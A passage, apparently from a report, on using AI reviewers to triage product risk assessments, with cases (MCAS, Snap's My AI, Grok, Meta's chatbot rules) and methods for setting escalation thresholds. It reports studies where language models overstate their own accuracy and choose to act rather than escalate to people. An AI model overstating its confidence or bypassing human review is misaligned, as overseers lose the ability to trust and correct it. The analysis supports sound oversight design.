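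The FAA first reserved the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers to review, then delegated them to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that MCAS should have counted as a novelty because it differed in important ways from the earlier MCAS on a Boeing tanker and used the tail surface in a way the regulations had never anticipated. With hindsight, the team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, and it had specific omissions in mind. For instance, the rules excluded the sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air from the assessment because it had not changed since the previous model and MCAS did not affect it, even though MCAS depended on its readings.

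Boeing's analysis also assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the tail would move a little over one degree in that time. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, long enough for the tail to move more than twice as far, and called the result "catastrophic". Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, and the congressional investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

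The sorting rule itself was also partly at fault, because even staff who concealed nothing would have left out the sensor when applying it. The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they decided to treat the MAX as a modified aircraft. It added that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved.

### Snap, TikTok and X

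Snap, the owner of Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. On 27 February it released My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to paying subscribers. In its first data protection impact assessment, dated three days before the launch, Snap rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" even after safeguards, and marked it "accepted". UK law requires a company to consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, before it starts processing data in a way that it still rates as high-risk after safeguards. Snap did not, and it repeated the entry in the next three versions of the assessment, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

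Snap later said the entry was a mistake. According to Snap, its staff had agreed on "medium" at meetings that week, but someone recorded the result wrongly and nobody noticed the error in later versions. A senior executive supported this explanation in a signed statement, and the Commissioner accepted it but noted some inconsistency in Snap's account. Either way, the file contained a warning that should have stopped the launch until someone resolved it, and a few lines of software could have enforced this more reliably than Snap's staff did.

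The ICO was also concerned about precedent. It provisionally found that Snap had not considered how My AI differed from Snapchat's search function and from ordinary search engines, and so whether people would share different things with it. My AI's early users were also younger. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in the seven weeks before Snap opened it to everyone. Anyone relying on Snapchat's overall figures would have badly underestimated the share of My AI's users who were children.

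In October 2023 the ICO threatened to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI. Snap produced a fifth, much more detailed assessment in November, almost nine months after the launch, and the ICO closed the case the following May without an enforcement notice. An official called the investigation "a warning shot for industry", according to ICO (2024). In its decision, the ICO accepted that Snap had now examined how My AI differs from search, but took no position on whether Snap was right to conclude that people would be "more tentative" with a chatbot.

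TikTok Lite, a separate version of the TikTok app, launched in France and Spain in spring 2024. It gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The European Commission feared that these rewards would encourage addiction, especially among children. If the scheme posed such a risk, the Digital Services Act required TikTok to assess it before launch. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over the assessment (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). TikTok did not, and the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April. TikTok suspended the scheme on 24 April and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it permanently from the EU (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

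The case ended with no finding of a breach and no fine, according to Communications Daily's *EC Closes TikTok DSA Case After Platform Ends Lite Rewards Program* (2024), so it never established how TikTok had classed the launch. The Commission's final decision, as quoted in Mateescu's *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok* (2025), a request for TikTok's "Critical Impact Risk Assessment", mentions that document, dated 31 March 2024. TikTok said it described an assessment done before the trial. TikTok may therefore have recognised the launch as important and assessed it, but less thoroughly than the Commission wanted. The launch is still a good example of a misleading precedent, because nearly everything in the app was familiar except the payment for watching.

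The Grok case is more serious, and regulators are still dealing with it. Grok is an AI chatbot built into X, and in late 2025 and early 2026 people used it to undress and sexualise photographs of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. By then X had published three annual risk reports under the Act, none of which assessed Grok. One report called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that X's controls were managing it and classed its spread as a "low risk item". On protecting minors, the reports dealt mostly with checking ages and controlling access to the platform, which leaves out children who have never used X but whose photographs someone else uploads.

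Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. The European Commission is investigating but had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026. In the UK, Ofcom opened its own inquiry in January 2026 (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). If Vergnolle is right about the law, X made its mistake when it decided what to include, before any sorting began. An AI reviewer can't correct that mistake unless someone gives it a list of everything the company runs.

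### Meta's chatbot rules, which people approved

Sending a case to people does not guarantee a good decision. Senior staff at Meta had approved the chatbot rules that Reuters reported on 14 August 2025. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and statements demeaning people for their sex, disability or religion. Five days later, ten US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, citing reports that Meta's leaders had grown impatient with product managers for "moving too cautiously" on chatbots. The senators asked how the rules had been reviewed and who had to approve them (Office of Senator Schatz, 2025).

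The senior reviewers had the document and approved it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a sorting system hid the rules from the right people, so a better escalation rule would not have helped. An automated system could have made the damage worse, because once reviewers approve a set of rules, any later feature that complies with them looks safe.

UK platforms had to finish assessing their risks to children by late July 2025, three weeks before the Reuters report. The Molly Rose Foundation's complaint to Ofcom therefore concerned an assessment that Meta should only just have completed. In October 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether Meta had failed in its duties to assess the risks of illegal content and the risks to children, according to its *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026).

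### Triggers, and a way to answer "none of these"

Hard triggers are the easiest defence to set up. They work best when software derives them from code and usage data rather than from the product team's answers. If Snap's system had blocked any launch with a "high" remaining risk, someone would have had to correct the entry or contact the regulator. An organisation can start with the examples in its legal requirements, such as the FTC order's list of material risks, and add a trigger after each incident.

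A trigger only catches dangers that somebody has already thought of. It is also tempting to make triggers too broad to sort anything. On a social network, "anything teenagers can use" covers almost every feature, so reviewers will soon start skimming. A narrower trigger, such as "anything that lets strangers contact teenagers or learn where they are", catches fewer risks but leaves reviewers time to examine the ones it does catch.

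A second defence is to allow the answer "none of these fits" and send every case that gets it to a person. Most forms and classifiers force a choice among existing categories, so a new danger ends up in the nearest one. It also helps if the product team and the AI reviewer each write a sentence or two on who could get hurt and how, before anyone sees the categories. The system then looks for a category that covers the harm they described. For Strava's map, the sentence might have been "someone could see where a group of people lives or works", which a category called "identifies an individual" does not cover.

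Teams will avoid this answer if it delays them, and models tend to pick one of the options they are given. The AI reviewer and any employee who knows the project should therefore be able to choose it without the team's agreement. The organisation should also count how often it is chosen. If that number is zero after a thousand cases, the most likely explanation is that people have learned not to choose it.

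### Detecting novelty

Novelty detection estimates how unfamiliar a case is, separately from how risky it looks. In a common method, software turns the text of each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It then measures the distance from a new case to, say, the ten past cases closest to it. If that distance is greater than it was for 99% of past cases, the new case goes to a person, however low its risk score.

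Novelty and hazard need to be measured separately. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers highlight any change in function as early as possible, regardless of its preliminary hazard rating. A mild early rating for MCAS was part of the reason nobody examined it more closely.

The method would probably catch the mood-reading headset. It is much worse at catching a case that differs from its precedents in only one respect, because a single unusual fact hardly changes the overall distance. Software also doesn't always measure a large distance for things a person would find unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than their own training photographs. False alarms are also common, because a harmless feature with a new name may look very unfamiliar.

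A new kind of risk also stops looking new over time, which is easy to overlook. If the first headset goes through on the low-risk path, the second will resemble a past case, and the tenth will look routine. The set of past cases should therefore include only those that a person has examined. Otherwise the system will class more and more cases as familiar without anyone having checked that they are safe.

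### What chemists do about unfamiliar molecules

Chemical safety has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Toxicologists use computer models to predict from a molecule's structure whether it will cause a particular kind of harm. In 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, agreed on five principles for judging such a model:

1. It predicts a defined effect.
2. Its algorithm is unambiguous.
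3. It has a defined domain of applicability.
4. Its developers have measured how well it fits known data and predicts new data.
5. If possible, there is a biological explanation for its predictions.

A model's domain of applicability is the range of molecules for which its predictions are reliable. Developers may define it by properties such as molecular weight, by the chemical fragments in the training data, or by the way the molecules cause harm. A molecule of ordinary weight can still fall outside the domain if it contains a fragment that the training data lacked. For such a molecule, the model should output "no reliable prediction" rather than "harmful" or "safe", and this output does not count as "safe".

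Drug regulators rely on this idea in ICH M7, a guideline on impurities that might damage DNA and cause cancer. Many impurities are present in tiny amounts, and testing each one in a laboratory would be slow and costly. Under the guideline, companies may instead use a computer to predict the result of the standard laboratory test, which checks whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria. They must use two complementary models, one built from experts' rules and the other from statistical patterns, and both should follow the OECD principles.

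| Expert-rule model | Statistical model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | The company may treat the impurity as non-mutagenic, with no laboratory test |
| Positive | Positive | The company tests the impurity or keeps it below a strict limit |
| One positive, one negative | | An expert reviews the evidence, and without a good reason to dismiss the positive result the company treats it as positive |
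| One negative, one outside its domain | | The company must assess the impurity further before treating it as non-mutagenic |

Regulators accept this form of auto-approval in a field where a miss could cause cancer. An expert may review a double negative, but the guideline does not always require it.

But the conditions that make it reasonable are hard to reproduce in a product review. The models predict the result of one well-defined test, and developers can check them against thousands of molecules that laboratories have already tested. No comparable test exists for whether a feature will help a stalker. A molecule's structure also does not depend on how the company describes it.

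An organisation can still borrow the idea of a written domain. It might let its AI reviewer clear changes to the appearance of existing screens, provided they add no new data, recipients or age groups. A person would review everything else, even if the AI rated it harmless with high confidence. At least at first, this would automate far fewer cases than the 90% in Meta's 2025 documents, but the organisation could widen the domain as people examined more kinds of case.

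Even the chemists' system has a gap at the start, because a model can only assess the impurities that someone lists. In 2018 regulators began recalling the blood pressure drug valsartan because it contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. A manufacturer had changed its production process in 2012, and the new process could create NDMA. Toxicologists would have recognised NDMA at once as part of a notorious family of chemicals, but the model could assess it only if someone had listed it.

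### Using a different model to check

ICH M7 calls for two models that work differently because two similar ones would tend to fail together. The nearest equivalent in a product review is pairing fixed rules with a language model. Using language models from two developers helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies.

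Changing what the second model reads may help more than switching to a different model. If the second model sees only the finished form, it lacks whatever information the form leaves out. It would do better to start from the design documents and code, and to list the ways someone could misuse the feature before it sees the first model's draft. Software can then compare the two models' lists and send any serious difference to a person. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, particularly about a danger that neither has much information on.

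### Grouping changes and reopening approvals

To catch a project submitted as a series of small changes, the organisation should compare each change with the last version a person reviewed, not just the last version released. If ten successive changes each alter 5% of what an app does with location data, each looks minor, but together they may alter half of what the reviewer approved. Software can link changes that share data, users or code, and trigger a full review once the total passes a limit or a year has passed.

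The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that aviation regulators consider the parts that affect a change as well as the parts a change affects, which would have brought the 737's unchanged sensor into the assessment of MCAS. It also told the FAA to refuse descriptions scattered among several documents. The first recommendation is hard to apply to a large app, because almost everything in it connects to everything else. If the groups of parts reviewed together are too wide, each small edit triggers a review of the whole product, and if they are too narrow, the original problem returns. Someone outside the product team should set the boundaries.

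Every other defence will let something through, so the organisation also needs a way to reopen approvals. When an incident occurs, it should find each approval that relied on the same precedent, requirement or assumption and have a person re-examine it. It can do that only if the system has a record of what each approval relied on, which is easy to keep from the beginning but nearly impossible to reconstruct later.

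Complaints and near misses should count as incidents too, or the organisation will learn only from serious harm. Recognising a risk is of little use if nothing changes. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The risk had appeared, largely unchanged, in the company's first four annual reports, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the finding.

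How much of a review is reopened matters as much as how quickly. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots what to do if the tail moved on its own. It left the aircraft in service and relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond correctly. The second crash came four months later, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days after that.

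## Setting the point at which a person must look

Hard triggers and novelty checks send some cases to a person whatever their score. For the rest, the organisation has to choose an escalation threshold, the score above which a person must review the case. A high threshold saves reviewers' time but lets more harmful projects through without human review, so choosing one takes both arithmetic and a judgement about how much harm to accept.

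### Deriving the threshold from costs

The arithmetic needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that a case carries a material risk
- *h*, the chance that a reviewer who examines a risky case catches the risk
- *C*, the cost of a miss
- *r*, the cost of a review

If the organisation auto-approves a case, its expected loss is *p* × *C*. If a person reviews the case, the organisation pays *r*, and a risk still gets past the reviewer with probability 1 − *h*, so the expected cost is *r* + *p* × (1 − *h*) × *C*. The review is therefore the cheaper option whenever

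*p* × *h* × *C* > *r*

Suppose a review costs $2,000, a miss costs $2 million, and reviewers catch 80% of the risks in the cases they examine. The threshold is then 2,000 / (0.8 × 2,000,000), which is 0.125%, or one case in 800. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in about 799 of every 800 cases at this threshold, but the work would still break even, because 800 reviews cost $1.6 million and give an 80% chance of preventing a $2 million loss.

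*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule for AI agents, which should act alone only if their chance of being right exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. The rule assumes the human reviewer is always right. With the figures above, it would require 99.9% confidence, and allowing for reviewers' mistakes lowers that to 99.875%.

The formula implies that companies should send more cases to people when AI makes reviews cheaper. If software gathers the documents and cuts the cost of a review to $500, the threshold falls to about 0.03%. By this reasoning, Meta's account of experts freed from hours of form-filling is partly an argument for more human review. If overwork instead halves *h* to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 0.25%. An organisation could then cite its exhausted reviewers' poor results as a reason to send them fewer cases, when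 it should first fix the reviewing.

### When the scores are wrong

The formula treats the system's score as a real probability. A score is calibrated if about 1% of the cases that the system rates at 1% turn out to carry a material risk. A system can rank cases well without being calibrated. Suppose it gives a score of 0.1% to cases whose true rate is 0.5%. It will auto-approve them, although a $2,000 review of each would prevent $8,000 of expected harm.

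Asking a language model how sure it is doesn't solve this. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence rather than how often they are right when they express it. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models are systematically overconfident, and the training that makes them helpful in conversation pushes their stated confidence even closer to certainty.

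The model's confidence scores can also be too coarse for the threshold. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the model outputs its confidence as a whole number, which the software divides by 100. A threshold of 99.875% falls between the top two values, 99% and 100%. The pipeline then corrects the scores using cases with known answers. This helps, but the correction needs a lot of data near a risk of one in 800, because 8,000 cases with that true rate contain only about ten risky ones.

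Letting the model decide when to escalate is riskier still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked whether they would act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when accuracy was about 53%, while for the smaller GPT-5-nano that point was about 91%. In a separate comparison without the accuracy figures, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The researchers also told one model, Qwen3.5-9B, that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. Its share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64%, though it reached 79% when the model also reasoned at length first.

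Newer models may do better. But neither size nor model family predicted the thresholds these models used, so an organisation can't assume that a model's threshold will reflect how serious different errors are for that organisation. A safer design has the model estimate the risk and ordinary software compare the corrected estimate with a threshold that people have set.

### Who should choose the cost of a miss

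For many harms, nobody knows *C* to within a factor of ten. In the example, the threshold would be 1.25% if *C* were $200,000 and 0.0125% if it were $20 million. Past misses can also be a poor guide to *C*, because most cost little and a few cost an enormous amount. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 misses cost $10,000 each and the other costs $2 billion. The average is about $2 million, but an organisation that has seen only ordinary misses would put *C* at $10,000 and set its threshold at 25%.

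A company also has a reason to choose a low figure for the harm from a miss, since much of that harm falls on other people. If a miss causes users $2 million in losses, but the company expects to lose only $100,000 in compensation and business, it might set a threshold of 2.5%, which is 20 times too high once the users' losses are counted.

Someone accountable for the harm, such as the head of compliance, should therefore choose *C*, rather than the product team or the manager who pays for the reviewers. That person should first consult the people who would bear the harm, or groups that represent them, and the board should approve the choice. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) divides the work similarly for banks and payment firms: "risk owners" set the acceptable error rates in advance, while operations staff supply the facts about audits and workload. When the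 review is a legal duty, *C* has to include harm to outsiders, because the duty usually exists to protect them.

Few committees will want to put a price on a child's safety, so it may be easier to ask them how many harmless files a person should read to find one case like this. With the same *r* and *h*, an answer of 800 implies a *C* of $2 million.

### A year of 30,000 cases

In a hypothetical example, an organisation handles 30,000 cases a year, of which 2%, or 600, carry a material risk. Its system escalates 10% of all cases, including 95% of those with a material risk.

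- People receive 3,000 cases, including 570 of the risky ones. The other 2,430 are false alarms.
- The system auto-approves 27,000 cases, including 30 risky ones. The miss rate is 30 in 27,000, or about 0.11%.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the same results can look good or alarming depending on which figure is reported. Of the 27,000 automatic approvals, 99.9% were right, but one in twenty of the 600 risky cases got through without a person seeing it. The first figure sounds better than it is because most cases were harmless. If the system had picked the 3,000 cases for human review at random, 98% of its approvals would still have been right.

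The next table keeps the 30,000 cases and the 3,000 escalations and changes the other two numbers.

| Cases with a material risk | Sensitivity | Risky cases that reach a person | Misses | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 594 | 6 | 0.02% | 2,406 |
| 2% | 95% | 570 | 30 | 0.11% | 2,430 |
| 2% | 80% | 480 | 120 | 0.44% | 2,520 |
| 5% | 95% | 1,425 | 75 | 0.28% | 1,575 |
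| 0.2% | 95% | 57 | 3 | 0.01% | 2,943 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 30 | 30 | 0.11% | 2,970 |

The system in the last row lets half of all risky cases through, yet it has the same miss rate as the original system with 95% sensitivity. So a miss rate means little unless the organisation also reports sensitivity or the share of risky cases. False alarms matter too, because people who rarely find anything tend to look less carefully. When 2% of cases are risky, reviewers see about four false alarms for each risky case, but at 0.2% and the same sensitivity they see more than 50.

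Reviewers may also miss some of the risky cases that reach them. If they catch 80%, they will stop 456 of the 570 risky cases and let 114 through, nearly four times as many as the system missed. Raising the reviewers' catch rate to 90% would stop 57 more risky cases, compared with about 19 more from raising the system's sensitivity to 99%.

The 0.125% threshold from the earlier calculation applies to each case. The organisation's miss rate of 0.11% is slightly below it, but that rate is an average over all 27,000 approvals, and some of them may carry a much higher risk. Suppose the 3,000 approvals with the highest scores contain 15 of the 30 misses. Reviewing them would cost $6 million and prevent about $24 million of harm, so this organisation should escalate many more than 10% of its cases.

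### Other ways to set a threshold

Organisations often start from something other than cost. The methods differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

| Method | What the organisation fixes | What then varies |
|---|---|---|
| Automation target | The share of cases that no person reviews | The number of misses |
| Staff capacity | The number of human reviews | The number of misses |
| Expected cost | The values of *C*, *h* and *r* | Workload and misses |
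| Ceiling on misses | The largest acceptable share of risky cases that go through | Workload |
| Learned deferral | A measure of how well people and software perform together | Which cases people see |
| Separate thresholds | A limit for each type of harm | Workload for each type |

An automation target is the hardest kind of threshold to defend. With a target of 90%, people would review 3,000 of the 30,000 cases in the example, however many were risky. If the share of risky cases rose to 12%, there would be 3,600 of them, and at least 600 would go through without human review even if the system ranked every case perfectly. The 90% in the documents that Allyn and Bond obtained may have been a forecast rather than a target. It fits Meta's assurance about low-risk decisions only if about 90% of the company's cases are low-risk, and a company should measure that share.

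Setting the threshold by staff capacity has the same flaw. U.S. authorities penalised U.S. Bank after it capped its money-laundering alerts to suit its staffing. Capacity does matter, because reviewers with too many cases do worse work. But when the queue is full, the organisation can delay launches or hire people, and either is better than quietly raising the threshold.

Learned deferral trains a system on records of how people and the model performed, so that it sends each case to whichever is more likely to get it right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for how much work a person has already done, and sets upper and lower limits on that workload. This is more realistic than assuming a constant *h* of 0.8. But the method needs good evidence of how people perform on many kinds of case, and it may learn to stop sending people the kinds of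 risk they are bad at spotting. That could reduce errors overall, but it would be hard to defend where the law expects a person's judgement on those risks.

### Guaranteeing a ceiling on misses

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses past cases to choose a threshold which keeps the expected rate of some error below a chosen limit. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) applies it to software that advises doctors, to limit how often the advice overlooks a disease. For a risk review it could work like this:

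1. People examine a set of cases in full and keep the *n* that carry a material risk. The developers must not have used these cases to train the system.
2. The organisation chooses a limit, such as auto-approving no more than 5% of risky cases.
3. Software tries different thresholds and counts how many of the *n* cases each would auto-approve. Call that number *k*.
4. It picks the highest threshold at which (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no more than 5%.

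The added 1 allows for the next risky case, which the system might also miss. With 199 known risky cases, the threshold can let through at most nine. With 19, it must catch all of them, and with 18 or fewer no threshold qualifies, so a person has to review every case. If 2% of cases are risky, finding 19 takes about 950 full reviews. A limit of 1% would require at least 99 risky cases and nearly 5,000 reviews.

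This guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of past cases, so an organisation with an unlucky set could still exceed 5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) compares the method with a stricter one, which keeps the error below the limit with 90% probability and is generally more cautious. In the simplest version of the review example, 90% confidence would require 45 known risky cases with none auto-approved.

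Both methods also assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, a condition that *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) states for conformal methods in general. Roughly, this means nobody could tell the old cases from the new ones by their statistical pattern. A new product line or a biased collection of old cases can break this assumption. If an organisation knows about risky cases only because its previous system flagged them or the press reported them, the collection will consist mostly of obvious risks, and the threshold will look safer than it is.

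It also matters which errors the guarantee covers. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that sorted lung cancer patients by their risk of dying within two years. It guaranteed that its output would include the true outcome for at least 90% of all patients. But 22.8% of patients died, and if all the errors fell among them, the output would include the true outcome for only about 56% of those who died. If only 2% of cases were risky, the same guarantee would allow the system to miss all of them.

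The researchers then adjusted one model's scores to match the death rate in the new group of patients. The share needing human review fell from 100% to 42.5%, while the overall accuracy measure fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system had cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. Setting a separate threshold for that group cut the figure to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of all patients to review. The sample contained only 28 deaths, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but as a matter of arithmetic, a guarantee that holds across all patients can still leave high-risk patients poorly protected.

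### Separate thresholds for different harms

A limit on total misses can hide a high miss rate for one type of harm. In the 30,000-case example, suppose 560 of the risky cases involve careless handling of data and 40 could expose children to grooming. If the system misses 14 of the data cases and 16 of the grooming cases, its overall sensitivity is still 95%, even though it has missed 40% of the grooming cases.

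*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) found a similar pattern in software that checks surgical videos for a safety step. The researchers held false confirmations to about 10% overall, but the rate was between 17% and 21% among videos on which experts disagreed. When they added a separate limit for the disputed videos, the share of correct confirmations that one version of the software made in time fell from 33% to 11%.

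A product review would face the same trade-off and should usually accept the extra work for severe harms. In a checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, recommends matching oversight to the level of risk, with lighter approaches for low-risk processing (EDPS, 2026). But each ceiling needs its own set of known risky cases. An organisation with only five past examples of a grooming risk can't calibrate a threshold for it and should use a hard trigger instead.

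### Canada's scoring questionnaire

Canada's federal government has a public scoring system that determines when a person must be involved. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, it must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. This questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 safeguard questions, worth up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%.

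The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out how much human involvement each level requires. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points and make the final decision. The threshold therefore applies to a whole system rather than to each case. A company could use a similar questionnaire to decide which kinds of review to automate, and then set thresholds for individual cases within those kinds.

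The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that prioritises claims gave the system 30 points. That score put the system in Level I, with no outside review and no required human involvement.

The questionnaire is open and consistent, and it gives outsiders something to check, which Meta's unpublished threshold does not. Its scoring has weaknesses that a company copying it should avoid:

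- **Unknown answers lower the score.** The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A poorly understood project can therefore look safer than a well-understood one. A risk review should do the reverse and treat missing information as a reason to escalate.
- **Safeguards can remove the human.** A project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III. With enough safeguard points it falls to about 81 points, or 48%, and no longer needs a human to make the final decision.
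- **Adding up points dilutes severe harm.** The questions on impact are worth at most 52 of the 169 points. A project with the maximum there and nothing elsewhere would score 31%, well inside Level II.

The form also collects little explanation. In the assessment of a system that sorts visa applications, only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026).

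Outside experts provide a partial check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) asks them to first confirm the level by comparing the answers with other evidence, and to go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancy that calls for a new assessment. But this review is compulsory only from Level II up, so outside experts may never check a project that lands in Level I because its team answered "unknown".

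### When to reset the threshold, and who may do it

A threshold depends on the model, the mix of cases and the reviewers, so the organisation should recalculate it when any of these changes. Even switching to another model from the same developer can shift the results, as the gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini suggests. Canada requires departments to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. Its guidance suggests more frequent updates for systems that handle many cases or operate in a fast-changing environment.

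The age of the audit evidence can also be a reason to require human review. Deng proves that past audits cannot establish today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it might be changing. Two organisations could have identical records up to this morning, even if one approves only harmless cases today and the other only harmful ones. Deng therefore adds an allowance that grows with the age of the evidence. Suppose the limit on the miss rate is 0.5%, audits put the rate at no more than 0.3%, and the organisation allows for a rise of 0.05 percentage points a month. After three months, the upper bound is 0.45%, so automation can continue. After five months, it is 0.55%, so the cases go back to people until new audits are ready.

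A company that automates 90% of its reviews should expect to save less than 90% of the work, because staff still have to audit some of the automated decisions to collect fresh evidence. In tests on three public datasets of financial transactions, with simulated audits and no allowance for change, Deng's method automated 84%, 67% and 81% of decisions. Including the audits, people still had to examine 24%, 46% and 43% of cases.

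Lowering a threshold should be easier than raising it. A senior reviewer who sees a worrying pattern should be able to lower it at once, since the worst result is some unnecessary work. Raising it means that people no longer see some cases, so it should require current evidence, a written reason and the approval of whoever set *C*. The product team should have no vote, and a launch deadline or a staff shortage should not count as a reason.

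Canada separates these roles to some extent. Departments answer the questions, but the Treasury Board's staff control the scoring and have revised it over the years, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The 2023 directive also required more senior approval for riskier systems, from a department's top official at Level III and from the Treasury Board at Level IV. It required no such approval at the two lower levels, where software may decide alone. Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, would have required a named senior official to approve those systems too.

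## Testing the AI reviewer and auditing the cases no person saw

An escalation threshold is only as reliable as the error rates used to set it, and an organisation has to measure those rates for its own system. It can test the AI reviewer on cases with known answers before launch and audit a sample of the AI's approvals afterwards.

### Tests before launch

The cheapest way to test the AI reviewer is to run it on the files of projects that people have already reviewed, and compare the results with what the organisation now knows about each project. The files must look as they did when the human reviewers first opened them. If a file still contains a reviewer's notes, or a safeguard that the reviewer asked for, it reveals the answer. This material can be hard to remove. In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 499 privacy impact assessments by US federal agencies to test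 language models, but could use only 73, because in the rest the analysis of the risks was too mixed in with the description of the system.

The test cases should also be more recent than the cases used to build the system. If the organisation splits its archive at random, versions of the same product will end up in both sets, and the system will look better at handling new projects than it is.

A replay should report the AI reviewer's sensitivity (the share of risky cases it flags) for each type of harm, instead of its accuracy. If 2% of cases are risky, a reviewer that approves everything is 98% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) shows a similar problem in tests of AI methods for deciding which papers a conference should accept. Measured against reviewers' scores, at a realistic acceptance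 rate, no method was more accurate than rejecting every paper. One method beat that baseline by 0.3 percentage points when measured against the conference's actual decisions.

In silent running, the AI reviewer scores live cases while people decide them as usual, without seeing its results. This tests the system on current products and badly completed forms, which an archive can't do. An organisation with 600 risky cases a year would see about 50 in a month, enough to expose a system that is badly wrong. But if only 40 of the 600 involve grooming, the month would include three or four of those, too few to judge how well the system handles them. Silent running also can't show how product teams will behave once the AI can approve cases. A team has a reason to explain its project properly while a person reads every form, but it may start using the words that produce an instant approval once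 it learns them.

For rare and severe harms, the organisation has to write its own test cases. It can turn known incidents into product files that leave out everything people learned afterwards, but a language model's training data may include accounts of the famous incidents. Invented cases avoid that problem. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, needed documents describing AI systems that broke the EU's AI Act, and hardly any real ones were public. They had a model describe a fictional system, then plan how it would breach a particular article, then write the technical documentation a company might submit. Simple prompts produced violations that were far too obvious, so they refined the method with lawyers. Their legal experts gave the results a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5.

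A risk team could do the same for stalking or self-harm. It helps to write the files in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether strangers can see a teenager's location, and check that the result changes. Another version should leave that fact out of the form but keep it in the code, because real files may have the same gap.

### Why matching past decisions is a weak standard

Scoring a replay by how often the AI reviewer agrees with the people who decided the cases rewards it for repeating their mistakes. For example, an AI reviewer would score well for approving Meta's chatbot rules, because Meta's staff approved them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 past cases carried a material risk, and the human reviewers caught 16. An AI reviewer that copied every decision would score 100% and miss four risky cases. One that caught all 20 and otherwise agreed with the human reviewers would score 99.6%, because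 the four cases they got wrong would count as its errors.

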